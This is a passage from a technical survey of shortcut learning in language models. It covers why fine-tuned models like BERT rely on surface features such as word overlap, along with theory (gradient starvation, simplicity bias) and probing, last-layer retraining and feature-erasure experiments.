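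In *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025), the small encoder ELECTRA-small did well on ordinary test data but much worse on a contrast set, which contains examples with small changes that can change the right answer. Fine-tuning on part of the contrast set raised its accuracy on harder tests. The paper warns that a contrast set with too many examples of one label could just teach the model to prefer that label. Before concluding that a model has started to use a linguistic feature, researchers need to test it on constructions and sentence types that are absent from the added examples.

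### What sentences from templates can show

Lovering et al. and Warstadt et al. generated their sentences from templates because they could not have run these experiments on ordinary text. In MNLI, nobody can list all the shortcuts, and a sentence that avoids word overlap may contain a negation that gives the model another shortcut. A template lets researchers change one feature while holding the others nearly constant, so they can set the counterexample rate exactly and attribute changes in the model's answers to that rate.

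Many of the sentences are strange, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter to a model that encodes the features, because a sentence's plausibility doesn't affect whether it contains an adjective. A more serious problem is that a model can learn the template, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised random tags. The separate test templates in MSGS guard against this, and for irregular verbs and adjectives the test words are also new.

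Results on template-generated data are a poor guide to how many counterexamples a real task requires. In MSGS, making 1% of the training examples counterexamples was enough to shift models pre-trained on only 10 million words toward the linguistic feature. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted about 11% of the training pairs with complete word overlap as counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, or about 6% excluding those that a model could handle by noticing a negation. Yet BERT, pre-trained on over 3 billion words and fine-tuned on MNLI, correctly classified only 28% of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS on average.

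The comparison is rough, because MNLI's counterexamples are varied and sit among hundreds of thousands of other pairs. But the gap is in the direction that Lovering and colleagues' account predicts if entailment is much harder to extract than an adjective or a verb ending. Warstadt and colleagues make the same point about RoBERTa-base, which tended to prefer linguistic features in their tests, although similar models still adopt surface rules on inference data. To judge entailment, a model has to combine syntax with word meanings and knowledge of the world. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pre-training to represent and prefer such a feature than they need for any feature in MSGS.

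## Why training settles on the easier feature

Lovering and colleagues found that models need more counterexamples when the target feature is harder to extract than the shortcut, but their experiments did not explain why. Part of the explanation is that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes the weights in small steps. As a result, a model can still rely on the shortcut when it can detect both features and has some counterexamples in its training data. This happens even in a classifier with only two weights.

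### A classifier with two weights

Suppose that each example consists of two numbers. The shortcut is +3 or −3, the target feature is +1 or −1, and the correct label always equals the target feature. In natural language inference, the shortcut might stand for word overlap and the target feature for who did what to whom. The shortcut's larger size represents a feature that stands out more in the representation. The classifier computes

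score = (shortcut weight × shortcut) + (target weight × target feature)

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. In a share p of the training examples, the two features have opposite signs. These conflict cases play the part of counterexamples.

Both weights start at zero, so every example has the same influence on the first step. That step moves each weight in proportion to the average of its feature multiplied by the label. For the target feature, that product is always 1. For the shortcut, it is 3 when the features agree and −3 when they conflict, so the average is 3(1 − p) − 3p, or 3(1 − 2p). After one step, the shortcut's weight is therefore 3(1 − 2p) times the target's.

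In a conflict case with the label +1, the score is proportional to 1 − 9(1 − 2p). The shortcut's strength is squared in this score because a stronger feature has both a larger value and a larger weight. The classifier gets conflict cases wrong when 9(1 − 2p) exceeds 1, or p is below 4/9, so the first step favours the shortcut even if conflict cases make up 44% of the training data. For a shortcut k times as strong as the target feature, the threshold is (1 − 1/k²)/2, which is 37.5% when k is 2 and zero when the features are equally strong.

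The outcome of further training depends on whether there are any conflict cases. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can label the training data without error, gradient descent on the usual losses gradually turns its weights towards the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, where an example's margin is its score multiplied by its label.

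If p is zero, the smallest weights that reach a margin of 1 are 0.3 on the shortcut and 0.1 on the target. A later conflict case gets a margin of −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the model misclassifies it, and more training does not help. Both features fit the training data perfectly, but training favours the stronger one. In this example the strong reading of the assumption fails.

If p is even slightly above zero, the conflict cases must also have a margin of 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are now 0 for the shortcut and 1 for the target, so the classifier should end up using the target feature alone, but only very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the maximum-margin solution typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t.

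The path of the weights can be solved exactly if the loss on each example is e^(−margin) and the steps are small. The shortcut weight rises to ln((1 − p)/p)/6 and stays there. The target weight keeps growing, and once it exceeds three times the shortcut weight, the classifier gets conflict cases right. The times below are the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Share of conflict cases | Training time until the classifier gets them right |
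|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 44 |
| 0.1% | 480 |

Making conflict cases ten times rarer means the classifier takes more than ten times as long to get them right. When they make up 1% of the data, the classifier is 99% accurate from the first step, so a developer watching its accuracy would see little reason to continue training. The shortcut also keeps some influence long after the classifier answers correctly. Its contribution to the score falls to half that of the target feature at a training time of about 490, but doesn't fall to a tenth until about 48 billion.

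The target feature is present and perfectly predictive throughout, but a model trained for the usual length of time can fail to learn to use it. This may partly explain why BERT kept improving on HANS long after its MNLI score had levelled off.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved a general version of this result for linear classifiers and tested it on neural networks. They put two copies of each image in a training set, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut.

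### Memorising the exceptions

The two-weight classifier can only get conflict cases right by using the target feature. A real network can also get them right by memorising incidental details of each example.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added such details to a similar example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input had a shortcut of strength 10, a target feature of strength 1 and 298 random numbers. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label about 90% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier labelled every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was usually wrong.

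The classifier had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the random numbers of the hundred or so exceptions. When each example has many random numbers, the patterns of different examples barely overlap, so weights fitted to the exceptions hardly affect the other examples. Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions needs smaller weights than relying on the weak target feature. Puli and colleagues proved that if the exceptions are few, the shortcut is strong and there are enough random numbers, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the target feature. Longer training can't solve the problem in that case. The result holds even if the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

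A network as large as BERT could memorise the particular words of MNLI's few counterexamples to word overlap without learning anything general about grammar. BERT evidently does more than that, since Tu and colleagues found that its accuracy on HANS depends on those examples. But memorisation could help explain why counterexamples improved its performance on PAWS-QQP so little.

### Gradient starvation

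A shortcut can also weaken the training signal for learning the target feature. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. Under cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, an example's influence on training is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two labels, this value starts at about 0.5 and drops to 0.02 once the shortcut makes the network 98% sure of the right answer. Even if the example illustrates the target feature well, it then contributes only a twenty-fifth as much to learning that feature.

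*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proves, for a simplified case, that strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two labels, two features that overlap slightly across the examples, and a network so wide that training hardly changes the features it computes. This last assumption, the neural tangent kernel regime, lets researchers treat the network as a linear classifier over a fixed set of features.

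Their best-known experiment uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. Replacing the usual penalty on large weights with one on large output scores raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The penalised network still learned the colours, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour.

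This is not a clean test of starvation, because 25% of the dataset's labels are incorrect and colour therefore predicts the training labels better than shape does. Classifying celebrities' hair as blond or dark from photographs avoids that problem. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data for this task, and ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men. A variant of the penalty, with settings that Pezeshki and colleagues tuned separately for each hair colour, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

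### Simplicity bias

In the two-weight example, the shortcut is stronger than the target feature but no simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, examined features that differ in complexity, which they measured by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the labels. The boundary needs only one piece if all the negative examples lie on one side of zero, but six if the labels alternate in seven bands.

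Suppose two features both predict the label perfectly, but one separates the classes with a single cut, while the other has three bands of values with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer trained on both provably relies almost entirely on the single-cut feature, and its weights on the other barely move from their random starting values. The proof covers a particular loss and type of starting weights, but experiments with several kinds of network gave the same result.

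In one of their experiments, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of several seven-band features predicted it every time. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy. When the simple feature was also available, they reached only about 95% on new data, and scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Accuracy on the training data was at least 98%, so the networks had probably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a better feature.

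*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that this line of work relied on partly artificial data because it lacked a general definition of a feature. The paper defines simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. A feature's complexity in the raw text may also be the wrong measure for a pre-trained model. Identifying the subject of a sentence is complex if a network starts from a string of words, but it may take a single cut if earlier layers have already identified it.

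### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. Availability is close to what Lovering and colleagues measured with description length.

Hermann and colleagues created data in which they could set how well each feature predicted the label and how available it was. The target feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and they made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The networks relied on the shortcut more than that classifier did, and they could rely on it more than on the target feature even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward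 the shortcut.

In their theory of very wide networks with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Here a is the feature's scale, which sets its availability, and μ is the distance between its average value and the dividing line, which sets its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, compared with 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right 60% of the time. The network is therefore more sensitive to an 85% shortcut than to a 90% target feature if the shortcut is 1.3 times as available, whereas a 60% shortcut would have to be more than five times as available. These thresholds are rough because the proof relies on several approximations.

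Linear models in Hermann and colleagues' study had little bias, which seems to contradict the two-weight example. The likely reason is that examples with different labels overlap in the study's data, so the loss has a minimum. At that minimum, doubling a feature's scale halves its weight and leaves the predictions unchanged. In the two-weight example, the loss has no minimum and the weights keep growing during training, so the classifier's behaviour depends on how long it has trained.

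Hermann and colleagues also trained an image network to recognise types of birds against backgrounds that usually matched the type. As backgrounds became more predictive, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy. They still found a background bias in networks pre-trained on a large collection of photographs.

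Availability can also depend on the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut is easier to learn when it agrees with the label more often. In one experiment, the network first learned to give the most common label every time, so that label became a shortcut. This makes a feature's predictivity and availability harder to separate in ordinary data than in artificial data.

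### How easy features dominate a representation

The studies so far explain why a network might fail to learn a harder feature, but a pre-trained model has often learned it already. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes an experiment that is more relevant to fine-tuning. It used a network trained to output two features of 32 binary inputs separately. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on new data.

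The easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the network's last hidden layer than the hard one did. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two main directions of variation, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they restored at least two more directions. The network used both features, since changing the layer's vectors along one feature's direction reversed its outputs for that feature and left its outputs for the other unchanged.

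They then trained new classifiers on these representations, for a task whose label agreed equally often with the easy feature and the hard one. When the agreement was weak, the classifiers relied on both features about equally. As it became stronger, they relied increasingly on the easy one. A classifier may therefore neglect a hard feature even when the network beneath it has learned that feature perfectly. Adding an output layer to BERT is a similar case, although ordinary fine-tuning also changes the layers underneath.

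Grammar is sometimes the stronger feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to report properties of English sentences, such as their structure, main subject and tense, using sentences from a small artificial grammar. Sentence structure accounted for the most variation in the last layer of the encoder, the part that reads the sentence. In the layer before the output, which nouns filled particular roles accounted for more, apparently because there were many possible nouns to report.

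### From toy features to language

Most of this theory concerns artificial features or images, and networks that start from zero or random weights. Entailment depends on many features at once, and nobody can assign each a strength, as in the two-weight example. Developers also commonly fine-tune with variants of the training method Adam, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes which solution training favours.

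More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer that must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is true, which no linear classifier can compute. A linear shortcut competes with the target feature and eventually suppresses it, and inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. By contrast, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on coloured digits learn colour first but later rely mostly on shape. The standard version of that dataset contains many conflict cases, which would explain the difference. The same study found that randomness in the data can keep the shortcut dominant.

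In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) apply the idea of gradient starvation to transformers, mainly using computer code. By "syntax" they mean frequent local patterns such as equals signs and semicolons, which are surface features in the sense used here. By "semantics" they mean long-range links, such as the one between a variable and the line that defines it, which are more like linguistic features.

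The theory concerns attention, which a transformer uses to draw information from other words. Attention weights add up to 1, and the training signal for attending to a word is proportional to the weight the word already has. If a distracting symbol scores 5 points higher than the right word, the right word gets less than 1% of the attention, and its training signal shrinks accordingly. In a small transformer trained on artificial code, blocking the training signal from the frequent symbols, or removing those symbols, led the model to link variables sooner.

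Zhao and Du also fine-tuned two large models with an extra loss term that rewarded eight attention heads for attending to the right earlier word. They tested the models on WinoGrande, a benchmark for resolving difficult pronouns.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 84.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 86.3% | 89.6% |

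Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, but the extra term added about three points. This suggests that end-to-end training had not made full use of the links between pronouns and nouns. The result is weaker evidence for gradient starvation, because a separate program supplied the links for the extra term and the models may have benefited from that information.

### When the harder feature wins

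Hermann and colleagues' rule implies that a model can rely on a less available feature if that feature is predictive enough to make up for the gap in availability. Pre-training can also reduce that gap by making a linguistic feature more available. This fits Warstadt and colleagues' finding that models with more pre-training needed fewer counterexamples, although the rule comes from networks without pre-training.

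If the training data contain conflict cases, a network can also learn to use the harder feature through longer training, provided that it can't easily memorise those cases. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in their simplified tasks, linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut if it agrees with the label as often as it conflicts, and if the examples where it agrees are no harder to separate by the target feature than those where it conflicts.

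A different loss can help too. In the two-weight example, any reliance on the shortcut gives agreeing examples a larger margin than conflict cases. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that push all margins towards the same value, which forces the shortcut's weight to zero. They proved that equal margins have this effect in their linear example when there are more examples than features, and found that the losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. Such a loss can't help when there are no conflict cases, because relying on the shortcut then also gives every example the same margin. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) proposes larger training steps as another remedy.

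Lampinen and colleagues found exceptions to the dominance of easy features. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. Small networks trained for long enough with Adam and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. Teaching a network the hard feature first reduced the easy feature's dominance but did not eliminate it.

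Pre-training does not ensure this favourable order. A language model learns grammar before it sees any inference pairs, but it also learns to represent each word's identity, and a network needs little more than that to detect word overlap.

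## Which features survive fine-tuning and which are used

A fine-tuned model may ignore grammar because it learned to rely on an easier feature, or because it lost the grammatical information in its pre-trained weights, which the usual fine-tuning procedure does nothing to protect. If training on MNLI erased the information about who saw whom, developers would need to protect the representation. Otherwise, they need to change how the model uses it.

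### Probing BERT before and after fine-tuning

Before Pavlick raised the possibility of erasure in the Gothenburg seminar, she had helped to test it. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing, then trained Tenney and colleagues' edge probes on each version. The table shows the F1 score on the original BERT and the change after fine-tuning. For comparison, the last column shows the change when the probe receives vectors for the words in isolation.

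| What the probe predicts | Original BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Words in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −9.0 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −24.1 |
| Grammatical relation | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −15.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −13.6 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −5.8 |
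| Finer properties of participants | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −6.6 |

Repeated fine-tuning runs differed by about 0.7 points either way, so most of the changes after fine-tuning on MNLI are no larger than chance variation. The probe for semantic roles lost only 0.4 points, so wholesale forgetting can't explain why BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI get most of HANS's swapped pairs wrong.

Merchant and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer. They took 5,000 words in context, calculated the similarity between each pair of word vectors, and correlated the similarities before and after fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the layer still arranges the words as it did before. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation was 0.84 even in the second-to-last layer. Fine-tuning on SQuAD changed the layers above the seventh, while fine-tuning on parsing changed BERT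 from the fourth or fifth layer upwards.

MNLI accuracy also held up when all but the last few layers were frozen, and a network cut down to half its layers or fewer came close to the full model. The paper concludes that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing. A sum of word vectors scored 65% on the same task, which is consistent with that conclusion.

However, their main probes could draw on a mixture of all the layers, so they could have detected a feature in the lower layers even if it had vanished from the top one. The output layer of a fine-tuned BERT receives only the top layer as input, so it would not have access to that feature.

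### What the top layer loses

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, probed each of BERT's layers separately and found much larger losses. One probe had to detect swapped neighbouring words, as in "The saw lawyer the actor". Guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the top layer after fine-tuning on MNLI or QQP, a set of question pairs labelled for whether they mean the same thing.

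| Fine-tuning examples | After MNLI | After QQP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| 2,500 | 76.8% | 81.4% |
| 7,000 | 74.4% | 77.5% |
| All (393,000 and 364,000) | 63.7% | 54.1% |

After full training on MNLI, accuracy fell by 20 points in the top layer, 8 in the seventh and 2 in the second. The number of training steps caused the drop, rather than the variety of the examples. When Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on only 2,500 or 7,000 MNLI pairs, repeating them for as many steps as one pass through the whole dataset, top-layer accuracy came within 1.6 points of the result from the full data.

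This loss may be less serious than it looks. The probe tests whether a model notices a scrambled sentence, which an inference model has little reason to do. A model also needs word order to tell the lawyer-and-actor sentences apart, but there it has to work out who did what to whom. These are evidently different abilities, since Tu and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning on MNLI improved results on HANS, whereas here more steps lowered the probe's score. The loss may still have contributed to the poor scores on PAWS-QQP of models trained on ordinary QQP pairs.

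A probe's score can also change because information has moved from one vector to another. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach et al., 2020) tested three encoders with two kinds of probe. One received only the vector at the start of the input, which the output layer reads, and the other received the average of all the vectors. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, probes on the upper half of its layers were better at detecting swapped words. Their accuracy rose by 5.4 points with the first vector but only 1.7 with the average. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from moving existing information into the vector that the output layer reads.

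Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the sentiment of film reviews instead lowered accuracy by 7.2 points with the first vector and 4.9 with the average. Mosbach and colleagues caution that the information may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't detect. But a model with a linear output layer can't directly use information in that form unless further training makes it linearly decodable again.

Fine-tuning weakens different distinctions depending on the task. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) studied the clusters that words with the same label form in the vector space. Fine-tuning pushed clusters with different labels apart but largely kept their arrangement. Even in the higher layers, the distances between clusters after fine-tuning correlated with the original distances at above 0.5.

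They then examined the 40 functions that a preposition can have in their data. A probe on the original BERT-base identified the function 87.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.6% after fine-tuning on the same task and to 88.5% after fine-tuning on a closely related one. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, it fell to 83.2%, and each function's cluster moved closer to its nearest neighbour. Part-of-speech tagging uses the same label for all prepositions, so training on it pulls together words that must be kept apart to identify their functions. If MNLI's labels seldom depend on who did what to whom, training on them does little to keep those differences large.

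### Changes that probes miss

Stable probe scores don't prove that nothing has changed either. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on four question-answering datasets. The probe for semantic roles scored 81.1 before fine-tuning and between 77.7 and 80.7 afterwards. Replacing the correct answers in two of the datasets with random phrases ruined the models' question answering, but the probe still scored 74 to 75.

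They next chose a task that should require a particular linguistic feature. Quoref is a set of questions that depend on coreference, the relation between expressions for the same person or thing. One passage introduces the hitman Frankie Bono, and later "he" goes to buy a revolver. To give the buyer's first name, a reader has to connect "he" with Frankie. Ray Choudhury and colleagues filtered out questions that a simple rule could answer and questions that a model could still answer after they replaced the pronouns with random strings.

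On the remaining questions, a fully fine-tuned model scored 38.4 F1 and one with a frozen encoder scored 6.8. Yet the two encoders scored almost the same on a coreference probe, at 83.1 and 81.7.

This is because about 78% of the pairs in the probe's test data do not corefer, so a probe can score 78% by always answering "no". The overall score hid most of the improvement that Ray Choudhury and colleagues found when they scored the two labels separately. The encoders that had done best, which were trained on Quoref, were 13 points more accurate than the original BERT on pairs that do corefer and 1 point less accurate on the rest.

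Memorisation by the probe can also hide losses. After fine-tuning on random answers, the probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell by 4 points overall but by 12 on words whose tags it could not have memorised. Merchant and colleagues used many of the same probing datasets, so the small changes they measured may understate the real ones.

The Quoref result supports the weak reading of the assumption, since training on a task that needed coreference led the model to represent it better. It also means some of the useful information came from fine-tuning rather than the pre-trained representation.

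### How fine-tuning can distort a good feature

Fine-tuning can also do harm without erasing anything, by changing a feature for some inputs but not others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved that this happens in a simple linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

Suppose a pre-trained network computes a single feature, the sum of two inputs *a* and *b*, and the correct answer is always three times that sum. The output layer multiplies the feature by a weight that starts at zero. In every training example, *b* is 0.

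If training changes only the output weight, that weight rises to 3 and the system is right for all values of *a* and *b*. Fine-tuning also changes the feature. The update to each input's weight is proportional to the input, so the weight on *a* grows while the weight on *b* stays at 1. Training stops when the output weight times the weight on *a* equals 3. With small steps, this happens when the output weight is about 1.59 and the weight on *a* is about 1.88. The system then makes no errors on its training data, but when an example contains only *b*, it outputs 1.59*b* instead of 3*b*.

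The damage comes from starting with an untrained output layer, which forces the feature to change while the output layer is still learning. To remedy this, Kumar and colleagues train the output layer alone first, then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, this brings the error to zero before fine-tuning begins, so the feature does not change. In their experiments with real networks, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

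They compared the methods on ten image datasets, each with ordinary test images and others unlike the training data.

| Method | Ordinary test images | Images unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training the output layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Output layer first, then fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did worse on unfamiliar images only when the pre-trained features were good and the images differed a lot from the training data. Stopping fine-tuning early did not solve the problem.

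None of the ten datasets contains text, but Merchant and colleagues saw part of the same pattern in BERT. Fine-tuning on MNLI changed its vectors for MNLI pairs much more than its vectors for Wikipedia sentences. Distortion could therefore affect sentences, including many in HANS, whose constructions are rare in the fine-tuning data.

Feature distortion is unlikely to be the main reason for the HANS failures, however. Distorted features would cause errors, but there is no obvious reason that nearly all of them would lean towards "entailment", as errors from relying on word overlap do. Bhargava and colleagues also found no improvement on HANS when they froze the pre-trained weights and trained only adapters.

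### Refitting the output layer

If a useful feature survives in the top layer, a new output layer should be able to use it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) proposes a test of this that can also repair a model that relies on a shortcut. Researchers discard the model's output layer, freeze the rest, and fit a new linear output layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The new layer can do well only by using the target feature, or something else that goes with the label, in the vectors the frozen layers compute.

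*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to four image datasets and two text datasets, and measured accuracy on whichever group of examples a model handled worst. In one dataset, the model has to tell land birds from water birds, and most birds appear against a matching background. Ordinary training gave 68.8% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, and refitting the output layer raised this to 91.1%. The model had already represented the birds well, but its output layer had relied too much on the background.

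They compared this with group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO reached 90.6% on the birds without refitting, far above ordinary training, but its 90.0% with refitting was slightly below what ordinary training reached with the same step. Its advantage had therefore come mainly from a better output layer rather than better features.

The text datasets were MNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In MNLI, the shortcut was to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negation such as "never". In CivilComments, it was to label a comment toxic if it mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The pattern was the same as for images. After refitting, none of the specialised training methods beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points on any of the six datasets. Pre-training affected the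 quality of the features much more. It was crucial for BERT on MNLI, although the choice of pre-training text mattered less.

Pre-training supplied most of the features needed for the bird dataset. Without fine-tuning on that dataset, an image network with a suitable output layer reached 88.2% on the worst group, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning contributed more on the other three image datasets.

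For language, these results show that an output layer can fail to use useful information, but they don't show what that information is. A refitted model that correctly labels a contradiction without "never" may be using who did what to whom, or it may be using word overlap, which the balanced data did not control for. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's probe on HANS comes closer to testing grammar. It was more accurate than the model's own answers but still misclassified more than a quarter of the pairs, so a better output layer might not be enough.

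Refitting also requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and collect examples where it fails. If the shortcut still predicts the label in the new data, the new layer is likely to rely on it for the same reasons the old one did.

### Erasing a feature from the vectors

Refitting shows what a model could do with a different output layer. Researchers can test whether a model actually uses a feature by removing that feature from the model's vectors and seeing whether the model's answers change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT's word predictions.

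Their method starts with an ordinary linear probe. Suppose the probe distinguishes nouns from other words by how far each vector points in a particular direction, w, which has length 1. To remove that direction from a vector h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

If h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6). Its product with w is 0, so the probe can no longer be used to identify whether the word was a noun. The distinction may still be encoded in another direction, so they train a second probe on the altered vectors and remove its direction too. They repeat this until a new probe scores at most one point higher than always giving the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes several directions.

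Finally, they pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with that on the original vectors. Removing any direction might lower accuracy, so they also remove the same number of random directions as a control.

BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because in this experiment it could see the words it had to predict.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
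|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the broad parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 points for removing the same number of random directions, so parts of speech clearly affected the prediction. Phrase boundaries had no effect at this point in the network, even though the probe's accuracy in identifying them was far above the 59% it would get by always giving the most common answer. A feature that is easy to detect with a probe may therefore have no effect on the prediction.

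Elazar and colleagues found no relation between a feature's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.085. That figure depends on how the damage is measured. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, and removing them did the most damage, but random removal did nearly as much. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises the correlation across the same six features to about 0.6. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few features, so the experiment can't settle whether probe accuracy is any guide to the damage.

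Another version of the test hid the target words, as in BERT's pre-training. Accuracy was 57% before anything was removed. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered it to 33%, compared with 55% for random removal. Removing information about grammatical relations lowered it to 4.7%, but so did random removal, so this version gives no evidence that BERT was using that information.

### Removing too much or too little

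The most obvious objection to erasure is that removing one feature may also remove part of another, because linguistic features correlate with one another and with simpler properties, such as a word's position in the sentence. Grammatical relations are an extreme case. Erasing them removes 738 of 768 directions, and few other features are likely to survive in the remaining 30.

Elazar and colleagues tested for such damage by attaching each word's correct label to its altered vector and training the prediction layer to use it. If the removal had destroyed only the intended feature, accuracy should have returned to its original level. Accuracy reached 97% for broad parts of speech and 93% for detailed ones, but only 74% for grammatical relations. When the words were hidden, accuracy for grammatical relations was 20%, compared with 57% originally.

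This control helps but is not conclusive. The extra training and the correct labels can improve predictions by themselves, so some of the recovery may hide other damage. They improved predictions by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed. The control is most convincing when it fails to restore predictions, as it did for grammatical relations.

Erasure can also remove too little. It guarantees only that a linear probe can't find the feature, and later parts of the network may still use a nonlinear encoding of it. If erasure has no effect, the model may therefore still be using information that the probes missed. Stronger probes would reduce this risk but increase the risk of removing other information.

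Where the feature is removed also matters. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the top layers. Their test can rule out only that layers after the removal use the information a linear probe can find.

### Reversing a feature

Another approach is to change a feature to its opposite. If w distinguishes singular from plural nouns, for example, researchers can subtract twice as much as in erasure:

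h′ = h − 2(w · h)w.

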